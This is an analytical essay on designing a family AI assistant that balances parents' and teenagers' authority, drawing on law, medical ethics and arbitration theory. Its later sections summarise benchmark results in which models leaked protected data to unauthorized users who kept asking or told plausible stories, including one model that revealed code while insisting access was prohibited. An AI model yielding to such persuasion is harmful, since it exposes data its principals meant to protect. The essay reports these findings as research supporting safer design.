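| A parent who is the source of danger | Depends on the child's age | False | True, but it shouldn't be this parent |
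| Two parents who disagree | Depends on the child's age | May be true of both | True, but the argument doesn't pick one |
| A teenager asking about health or religion | Often false | Doubtful on health, disputed on religion | Often false |

In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Grace Icenogle and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Reasoning and memory reached adult levels at about 16, but impulse control and resistance to peer pressure were still developing after 18. This suggests that a 15-year-old can discuss a sensible closing time in advance and still find it hard to stop when the time comes. That is a reason to ask for the child's view beforehand and then hold to the rule.

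Parents know less about a teenager than they did when the child was six. Stattin and Kerr found that parents learn mostly from what their children choose to tell them. A 15-year-old with an embarrassing symptom may be the only person in the house who knows about it.

The second premise is only usually true, which is a problem for a company that applies one rule to millions of families. Alerting a parent helps in most homes, but if the child has told the assistant that this parent hits them, the alert could lead to another beating. The company can't identify such homes from the account settings, though the child's messages may contain clues.

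The third premise is strongest when parent and child need a single answer, such as what time an account closes tonight. It is weaker when a teenager asks what Buddhists believe, because the question doesn't make a decision for the family and the parents remain free to teach their own faith. Some parents would reply that information shapes belief and that a child's religious upbringing is theirs to direct. This is a serious argument when the child is 6, but a 15-year-old has a strong claim to look into the question, and most will be able to do so elsewhere.

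Even if someone must decide, it needn't be the same person every time. The median rule and the monthly marks both produce a decision without ranking parent above child. The conclusion therefore also assumes that sharing authority works worse than giving it all to one person. That assumption has some force for a tired parent of three, because sharing takes more time and can mean negotiating every evening.

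### Standards from law and medicine

Lawyers and doctors have long had to decide when a child's view should count and when to override a parent. Applying their standards to a family assistant extends them to software, which they weren't designed for.

Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) requires governments to respect parents' role in guiding their children in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". Article 12 gives any child who can form views the right to express them in matters that affect the child. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity, but they don't have to let the child decide. In General Comment 25 (2021), the committee that oversees the Convention applied it to digital life. It said parents' monitoring should be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities, and that children shouldn't need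 parental consent to use online counselling services. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, so for an American family it offers moral guidance at most.

The Gillick test comes from an English case in which Victoria Gillick challenged official guidance that doctors could sometimes give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without telling their parents. The House of Lords ruled against her in 1985, by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide about treatment ends once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. A 14-year-old might pass this test for a vaccination and fail it for major surgery. English courts later allowed doctors to treat some competent teenagers who had refused, so a competent child's consent counts for more than a refusal.

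Under the best-interests standard, whoever decides should choose what is best for the child overall. The standard suits a judge who must choose between two separated parents, but it is too demanding for everyday family life, where parents reasonably weigh one child's interests against a sibling's or against their own need for sleep. Even people who agree on all the facts may disagree about what is best.

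Douglas Diekema, an American paediatrician and ethicist, proposed a harm threshold in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004). In his view, the state should override parents only when their decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm, not merely because another choice would be somewhat better. He also requires that the harm be imminent, that the treatment be necessary and likely to work, that no less intrusive option be available, and that most parents would find the intervention reasonable. Parents would cross this threshold by refusing a transfusion for a child who is bleeding to death, but usually not by putting off a minor operation.

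For the 15-year-old's three disputes, the standards point roughly as follows.

| | Homework | Hours | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving capacities and the right to be heard | Hear the child, and let them choose in subjects they handle well | The parent sets the time after hearing the child, and relaxes it with age | Alerts or broad topics, with transcripts only for a particular reason |
| Gillick | The child chooses, if they understand what copying will cost them | The child chooses, if they understand what losing sleep will do | The child's confidences stay private |
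| Best interests | Guided help, with a full answer when hints have failed | Whatever suits this week's work and sleep | Tell the parent when that helps the child on balance |
| Harm threshold | The parent's rule | The parent's rule | The parent's rule, unless telling the parent would put the child in serious danger |

The best-interests standard gives priority to neither the parent's instruction nor the child's. It makes the assistant, and so the company that built it, the judge of what is good for a child it knows only from typed messages. The company is unlikely to know better than both the child and the parent when that child should go to bed.

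The Gillick test is least convincing when applied to a child's hours of use. A 15-year-old may fully understand the effects of four hours' sleep and still be using the assistant at 1 a.m. The test fits privacy better, because it arose from a dispute a mother brought about confidential advice. In 2006 an English judge rejected another mother's claim that doctors must tell parents when a girl under 16 seeks advice about contraception or abortion.

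Diekema's harm threshold is about when the state may overrule a parent, so it supports parents who want transcripts less than it seems to. A company that doesn't offer transcripts isn't overruling anyone, just as a shop that sells diaries with locks isn't. The threshold can show when an assistant should refuse a parent's instruction, but not which powers a company should offer parents.

### The law in late 2026

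The US federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) prohibits commercial services from collecting personal information from a child under 13 without notifying a parent and obtaining the parent's verifiable consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining COPPA*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the rule that implements the act, effective June 2025, and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule applies to services aimed at children and to those whose operators know they are collecting a young child's data (Dupree and Bates, 2026, *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*).

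Under COPPA, the US children's privacy law, parents can now agree to the data collection an app needs without also agreeing to data sharing for targeted advertising. Nordqvist (2026), in *US children’s privacy rule separates ad data sharing from consent*, notes an exception for sharing integral to the service. Parents can also review what a service has collected from their child, which for a 12-year-old seems to include saved chats. The law gives the parent of a 15-year-old none of these rights, and it doesn't cover bedtimes or homework help at any age.

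*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), California's first law on companion chatbots, covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The law gives parents no controls, but when a company knows that a user is under 18, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

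California's SB 1119 is the successor to AB 1064, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. Newsom promised to work on another bill that would serve the "best interests of children". In his veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature analysis, he said it was wrong to prepare young people for AI by preventing them from using it. SB 1119 is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI also backed it (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*).

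Newsom signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026, but its main duties don't begin until July 1, 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the earlier law's duties towards known minors and doesn't delay the deletion. California laws normally take effect on January 1, so the old duties appear to lapse six months before the new ones start.

From July 2027, companies must set these defaults for children, which only a parent can change:

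- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day across the company's companion chatbots
- no memory carried from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions, mostly for users aged 16 and 17.

The time limits don't settle the dispute over hours, because a child could still use both hours between 9 and 11 p.m. They do change the parent's bargaining position. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults have to stay as they are. A child who wants more than two hours a day therefore has a reason to link, and a child who unlinks would presumably lose any extra time the parent had allowed. If returning to the defaults costs the child $d$, the earlier condition for staying linked becomes

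$$c(r) \le k + d.$$

A child who loses 4 from a 9 p.m. closing time, and would lose only 3 by unlinking, would leave under the old condition. If the parent has doubled the daily limit and the child values the extra time at 2, unlinking would mean losing 5, so the child stays. A parent could therefore allow more total time to make a strict bedtime acceptable. But the two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so the child could also spend two hours with one chatbot and then open another.

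Adam's Law doesn't address the homework dispute, but on privacy it requires companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may receive an alert. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law's text is more flexible. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If it notifies the parent, it must also tell the child, and it shouldn't notify a parent when doing so risks serious harm to the child. This exception, which protects children whose parents are a danger to them, is close to Diekema's threshold.

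A later provision has no such exception and requires a company to notify a parent "if practicable" when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. The law also preserves any right parents have under California's consumer privacy law to request a child's personal information, so some parents may be able to obtain chats that the app doesn't show them.

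Lawmakers relied on much the same view of parents as the Supreme Court did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the aim of SB 1119 and a companion bill as protecting children and "empowering parents with proper tools to protect their own children". Adam's Law doesn't rank one parent above the other, so it doesn't help when two parents want different limits. Meta, TikTok and Google have sued over a different California law, on social media (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*).

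In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how. They aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply. They treat parental controls as an addition to safe design, and recommend telling children when a guardian turns them on and protecting against guardians misusing them. The guidelines cover chatbots built into a platform such as a social network. It is less clear that they cover a separate assistant, because the act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, and a private chat doesn't do that.

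The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which isn't yet law, would close much of this gap. It covers AI systems as well as other digital services. When presenting it in September 2026, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* reported that an earlier draft would have restricted chatbots for children under 15.

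### Birthdays and gradual authority

American law changes a parent's powers on particular birthdays. COPPA's consent requirement ends at 13. Under Adam's Law, companies must let a parent disable access completely for a child under 16, but needn't offer this for a 16-year-old. The remaining protections end at 18, as ChatGPT's parental controls do. A parent may therefore lose the power to disable access on the day a child turns 16, even though the child is hardly more mature than the day before.

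A company can apply age thresholds without judging anybody's maturity, and families know in advance when the rules will change. But a single age for everything is bound to be too late for some decisions and too early for others.

To see why, let $e_c$ be the child's chance of making a bad decision, $e_p$ the parent's chance, and $h$ the harm that a bad decision does. Let $m$ be what the child loses when the parent decides instead, such as practice at making choices. The child should decide if

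$$(e_c - e_p)\,h < m.$$

Suppose the child's chance of a bad decision exceeds the parent's by 5 percentage points for every year the child is under 18, and $m$ is 1. If a bad decision causes a harm of 2, such as a poorly done worksheet, the child should decide from just after age 8. That age rises to 13 for a harm of 4 and to 16 for a harm of 10. These ages fall when the parent knows less than usual, as with a health question the child is too embarrassed to raise at home.

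California lets children aged 12 and over consent to outpatient counselling if the professional treating them judges them mature enough. An assistant could try to make the same judgment from a child's conversations, but it would have to build a detailed profile of the child. Children would also have a reason to sound mature, and the company running the assistant would have a financial incentive to judge them mature if it earns more from heavier use.

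Companies have been vague about what should change with age. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) proposes telling parents about changes to important settings when this is "consistent with the child's age and rights", but doesn't explain how this should differ between a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Research offers little help either, since a review of 53 studies, *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026), found limited evidence on how families negotiate authority and rules.

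Lawmakers could set a schedule themselves, but families differ. Mullin (2026) makes this objection in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, which discusses a bill in Congress that would prescribe how parents control teenagers' access to AI. Ambrose (2026) also prefers better parental controls to blanket bans in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Neither objection rules out a default schedule that a family can speed up or slow down. Such a schedule might give the child control over homework help in one subject at 13 and over the weekend closing time at 14.

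Alerts about grave danger can let a child have privacy earlier in such a schedule, because they reduce the harm that can come from keeping everything else private. Without them, privacy might come last, since a missed danger can do far more harm than a late night. In the example, if alerts cut the harm from 10 to 4, the child can take control of ordinary conversations at 13 instead of 16. This works only if the alerts are reliable, and in Common Sense Media's tests many never arrived.

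## Building menus into a family assistant

In a menu-style equilibrium, each principal has to offer a menu, and the outcome has to depend on both menus. ChatGPT's parental controls are a menu in the everyday sense, since they give the parent a list of options to choose from, but a child with a linked account can't submit a list of their own. The controls are therefore a precedence rule, however many options they contain.

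One can tell the two apart by holding the parent's choices fixed and checking whether a different submission from the child could change what the assistant does. If it couldn't, only the parent has a menu. By the menu theorem, a friendlier way of taking the parent's instructions doesn't give the child one.

### How employers and unions choose an arbitrator

Employers and unions choosing an arbitrator have much the same problem as the family. Two sides with different wishes must end up with one choice, and neither pays the other for it. Many arbitration agencies use a procedure called veto-rank. Both sides receive the same list, which has an odd number of names. Each side strikes just under half of the names and ranks the rest, and the agency appoints the candidate with the best combined rank among those neither side struck.

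To try this on homework, suppose the assistant can offer five levels of help: checking finished work, hints, a worked example of a similar problem, an outline of the answer, or the full answer. The parent likes hints best, then checking, a worked example, an outline and the full answer. The child likes the full answer best, then a worked example, hints, an outline and checking. (Many children would rank an outline higher, but this one finds outlines more trouble than they are worth.)

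If both are honest, the parent strikes the outline and the full answer, and the child strikes the outline and checking. That leaves hints and the worked example, and hints win on combined rank. But the parent was going to strike the outline anyway, so the child can strike hints instead and get the worked example. The parent may reason in the same way, leave the outline for the child to strike, and strike the worked example. If both do this, only the outline is left, which both rank fourth.

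De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, prove that no procedure in which both sides move at the same time can guarantee an efficient result that leaves neither side below the middle of its own ranking. In their laboratory test of veto-rank, players misstated their preferences in more than half the cases.

In their alternative, shortlisting, one side lists just over half the options, then the other picks from the list. If both look one step ahead, the result is efficient and neither side does worse than its middle-ranked option. De Clippel and colleagues report that shortlisting also did better than veto-rank in the laboratory.

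The length of the list matters a great deal. *Mechanisms to Appoint Arbitrator Panels or Sets of Judges by Compromise* (Barberà and Coelho, 2024) analyses a general version called the rule of k names, in which one side must list exactly *k* options. The table applies this rule to the same parent and a more typical child, who always prefers more help to less.

| Options the parent must list | Parent's best list | Child picks |
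|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hints | Hints |
| 2 | Hints, checking | Hints |
| 3 | Hints, checking, worked example | Worked example |
| 4 | Everything except the full answer | Outline |
| 5 | Everything | Full answer |

A parent who must list two options can offer hints and checking. The child likes checking even less than hints, so the child chooses hints and gets the same result as if there had been no choice. The number of options on a settings page is therefore a poor measure of how much say a child has.

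Barberà and Coelho also propose a contest that settles how long the list is and who writes it. Each side proposes a list, the longer list is used, and the other side picks from it. A fixed rule breaks ties. In the homework example, the parent proposes checking, hints and a worked example, and the child proposes a worked example, an outline and the full answer. Whichever list is used, the other side picks the worked example. Proposing a shorter list wouldn't change the result, and proposing a longer one would let the other side pick something it likes better. This comes close to a menu-style equilibrium without payments, since there are two menus and neither side can gain by changing its own.

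### A design for the family

A family could use a simpler version in which the parent always writes the list and the child always picks. The design below is a proposal and doesn't describe any existing product.

1. The company sets the provider floor and removes any option that would breach it.
2. The parent offers two or three regimes, such as ordinary nights and deadline nights, and lists at least three of the five levels of help for each.
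3. The child sees these lists and privately ranks the options they would accept.
4. The assistant uses the child's highest-ranked option on the parent's list. Both parent and child know this rule before they start.
5. If the list contains nothing the child accepts, the assistant only checks finished work.
6. The child can ask for a wider list for a particular assignment. The list stays as it is unless the parent agrees.
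7. Both can read a record of who proposed each rule, when it is due for review and which option the assistant used. The record contains nothing from the child's conversations.

The lists stay in force for a month, during which the child can declare up to five deadline nights. This limit works like the monthly marks. The record is adapted from Luo and colleagues, who suggest treating family rules as revisable agreements, with a note of who proposed each one, what it covers and when to reconsider it.

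Suppose the child always prefers more help and has a history essay to write. On an ordinary night, the parent's menu offers checking, hints and a worked example, and the child picks the worked example. The assistant shows how to build an argument about a different war, and the child writes the essay. On a deadline night, this parent would rather see an outline than a blank page, so the menu offers an outline instead of checking, and the child picks it. If the child is still stuck, they can ask for one full paragraph as a model, which the parent can approve from a phone. If the parent is asleep, the child works from the outline.

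The same rule works for hours. If the options run from 9 to 11 p.m. in half-hour steps, the parent lists the three earliest and the child picks 10 p.m. The median rule gives the same result with a default of 10 p.m. But if the company adds 11:30 p.m. and midnight, the parent must list four of the seven options, and a child who would rather stop too late than too early gets 10:30 p.m. Whoever writes the full set of options therefore has some of the power of choosing a default.

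Privacy needs its own list of options. If parent and child can't agree, the assistant should alert the parent only to grave danger, because it can always share more later. If they later agree to more sharing, the change should apply only to future conversations, because the child had the earlier ones under a different promise.

### Would the menus hold?

These menus are an equilibrium if neither the parent nor the child can do better by changing their own choice. Of the ten ways to list three of the five levels of help, nine include the outline or the full answer. On an ordinary night, the child would pick one of those over the worked example, so the parent has no reason to change the list. The child can't do better than an honest ranking, because the list is already fixed and the assistant uses the child's favourite from it. If the child rejects everything, the assistant only checks finished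 work, which is the child's last choice.

This holds within any one month. Over several months, a child who expects the parent to study the rankings before writing the next list has a reason to misreport them. The rankings are therefore private, although a parent will learn something from which options the assistant used.

Barberà and Coelho assume that each side knows the other's ranking, which isn't always true at home. A parent who knows that the child dislikes outlines can list hints, an outline and checking, and the child will pick hints, the parent's favourite. If the parent is wrong and the child prefers outlines to hints, the assistant gives an outline, the parent's fourth choice. Listing their own three favourites is safer for parents, because they then get at least their third choice, whatever the child wants. The result is also efficient, because any option the parent likes better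 was on the list and the child passed it over.

Both sides must also know how the assistant will choose. This premise is easy to meet, because the rule fits in one sentence.

Commitment is harder to build in. The proposed software would keep each list unchanged until the end of the month, with an exception for safety, but it can't stop a parent from taking away the phone.

The child can also get the full answer from another chatbot. Suppose the full answer is worth 10 to the child, a worked example 7 and hints 2. Guilt and inconvenience reduce the value of using the other chatbot by 5, so its full answer is worth only 5. The child stays if the assistant gives a worked example and leaves if it gives only hints, so this child's parent gives up little by listing three options. If guilt and inconvenience reduced the value by 9, the child would stay even for hints, and a parent who wants hints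 would do better with an ordinary precedence rule. The design is therefore least useful to strict parents with obedient children, and a company would have to make it optional.

### Would a language model carry out the choice?

The assistant also has to follow the rule. The best evidence on whether models do this comes from the Muses-Bench benchmark. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on it in three invented workplace scenarios, using software to simulate the users where the test needed a conversation. They did not study families.

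In the instruction scenario, two to ten users with stated levels of authority instruct a model at the same time. One score measures whether the model picks the right instructions to follow. Another, execution accuracy, measures how many checkable requirements, such as a word limit, it then meets. In the confidentiality scenario, the model guards something like a salary database for up to ten rounds while unauthorized users try to persuade it to give them access. A privacy score measures how well it keeps them out, and a utility score measures how well it serves authorized users. In the meeting scenario, the model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend.

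Most models did worse when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol's execution accuracy fell from 94.2 when the instructions were compatible to 86.8 when they conflicted, and GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2 to 91.2. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on utility, so it often failed to give information to people who were entitled to it. GLM-5.3 had the best average score but failed to arrange a valid meeting one time in five.

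Models released since then may well do better. But an assistant that broke the family's homework rule 9% of the time would do so on about two school nights a month, and a child who noticed would have a reason to keep trying.

Clearer written rules had mixed effects. Yang and colleagues gave four models a register of each user's identity and level of authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Execution accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also tried a gate that removed all lower-ranking requests before they reached the model. GPT-4o-mini gained 15.3 points, but Qwen3-30B didn't improve and may have become slightly worse. The researchers note that filtering can remove context a model needs.

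In another of their tests, people with junior job titles had the most authority. Three of the four models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority. A family assistant could have similar trouble with the words "mother" and "son". Even if the rule lets the son choose among three options, a model that defaults to the mother's authority might still give him hints.

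### Keeping the rule outside the model

In the proposed design, a few lines of ordinary code settle the dispute by comparing the parent's list with the child's ranking, and they give the same answer every time. The code then passes the language model a single instruction, such as "give a worked example", so the conflict never reaches the model. A timer enforces the closing time.

Persistence also works better on a model than on a timer. If a model grants one in 50 of the requests it should refuse, a child who asks 35 times has about an even chance of success.

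The safest way to protect the child's privacy is to keep the child's conversations out of anything the parent's side of the software can read, because a model can't reveal information it was never given. In one Muses-Bench conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorized user at first, but when the user gave a plausible story, it revealed the protected code while still insisting that access was prohibited. Yang and colleagues see leaks like this as a reason to check authorization outside the model, though they warn that no single safeguard is enough.

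Homework limits are harder to enforce in code because the model writes the help itself. Code can stop the child from leaving the chosen mode mid-chat, which Common Sense Media's testers were able to do with ChatGPT's study mode. But it can't easily tell whether a "worked example" is the child's own problem with the numbers changed. A second model could check each reply, but it would miss some violations and block some legitimate help, so the homework limit will probably remain less reliable than the closing time.

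### One assistant or several

Parent and child could share one assistant or have separate ones. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* studied 13 American pairs, each a parent and a child aged 13 to 15. After separate interviews, each pair returned for a two-hour session in which parents imagined future assistants from the child's point of view and children from the parent's. The families wanted several assistants, divided by role instead of by person, with clear boundaries between the household manager, the tutor and the therapist. One father said that information the therapist had shouldn't automatically be available to the others.

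The researchers turned this into a design in which each assistant has its own memory and asks permission before passing anything on. Parents set the criteria for when the therapist assistant must tell them something. When a child's situation meets those criteria, the therapist explains this to the child and helps them prepare to talk to the parent. If the child hasn't done so within an agreed time, the therapist tells the parent. If the danger is immediate, it tells the parent at once. This gives the child more control than an alert does, but the delay could be dangerous if the software misjudged the urgency. The families only imagined such assistants, and most were fairly well off. Parents and children wanted to keep talking to each other directly about serious matters.

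Muses-Bench gives some support to separating people as well as roles. Yang and colleagues reran the meeting scenario with a single organizer who spoke for everyone, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. In the confidentiality scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20.2 points over the conversation when several users were present, but by only 6.6 when it was alone with the person trying to gain access. Other models did better with several users present. GPT-5.2, for example, leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with that person and in none when legitimate users were also there. Yang and colleagues suggest that the legitimate users' presence helped the model keep to the policy.

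These results favour giving parent and child separate assistants with separate memories, and keeping the parent's lists, the child's ranking and the selection rule in ordinary code that serves both assistants. The child's tutor would need tonight's level of help but no other information about the parent's wishes. But neither assistant would have all the relevant information. If the parent told their own assistant that the child was sleeping badly, the child's tutor would still go on suggesting practice problems.

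### Families who made rules together

A family that can agree on its rules doesn't need two menus. In *Exploring AI Companions Together*, Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mothers and their children aged 13 to 15 for four weeks as they tried Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Parent and child first used it together, then the children used it alone, with brief daily check-ins.

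Before the children went off on their own, each pair filled in a worksheet. They sorted what they had seen into green flags (good), yellow flags (possibly worrying) and red flags (reasons to stop), and decided what to do next time. They planned to leave at once if a character turned sexual or threatening, and not to use the characters for homework because the characters got facts wrong. Some families found it awkward to leave mid-conversation, so they prepared a short goodbye.

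These rules came from shared experience, which probably made them easier to agree on. Parents also learned things they wouldn't have learned from a settings page. One mother found that her son was slow to notice the sexual undertones in a conversation, while other parents were pleasantly surprised by how sensibly their children behaved.

Children didn't always follow the rules they had agreed to. One 13-year-old had agreed to leave when a character was rude, but stayed when she found that rude characters were fun to play with. Her mother said she "didn't care about the rules". Another child said he felt freer to insult the characters when his mother wasn't there.

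Gupta and colleagues worked with families who mostly described trusting, open relationships and had high incomes. Only one of the children said they had used an AI companion, so few had an established habit to defend. A 15-year-old who has relied on full answers for a year would probably negotiate harder. The worksheet could still be a good first step in the proposed design, because a parent who has tried the five levels of help with the child will write a better list.

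### A trial with families

The studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed mostly record the rules families say they want. A trial could test the proposed design in everyday use.

The trial would recruit families in which a parent and a child aged 13 to 17 disagree about homework help or hours, and assign them at random to three groups for a school term. The first group would use ordinary parental controls. The second would use the same controls after a joint session like the one in the Character.AI study. The third would have the joint session and then use the two-sided menus. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether any benefit came from the menus or from the joint session.

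Once a month, researchers would privately ask parent and child to rank the options again. They could work out whether either would have done better with a different list or ranking, which would test the equilibrium directly. They would compare the option the rule selected with the help the assistant gave. They would also count how often parents overrode a list, and ask the children in confidence how often they used another chatbot instead. Short essays written without AI at the start and end of term would show whether the children were learning to write.

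With 80 families in each group, the trial could reliably detect a rise from 50% to about 71% in the share of children who stay with the family assistant. Detecting a smaller rise would require more families. Five of the 16 families who began the Character.AI study withdrew because of the time it took. At that rate, the researchers would need to start with about 350 families to finish with 240, and more might well withdraw over a whole term.

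Some families in the last group should swap roles, with the child writing the list and the parent picking from it. Whoever writes the list has an advantage when parent and child share more than one of their top three options. For example, with the child who dislikes outlines, the parent can get hints by writing the list, while the child can get a worked example by writing it instead. Many parents would refuse to swap, and it would be useful to know how many.

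In all three groups, the provider floor and the alerts about grave danger would stay on. The children would give their own consent, and researchers would keep the children's answers from their parents unless someone was in danger.

If families in the middle group did as well as those with two-sided menus, companies should help parents and children talk and leave the menus out. If the children with menus used other chatbots as often as those under ordinary controls, the design would lack the benefit most likely to persuade a parent to adopt it.
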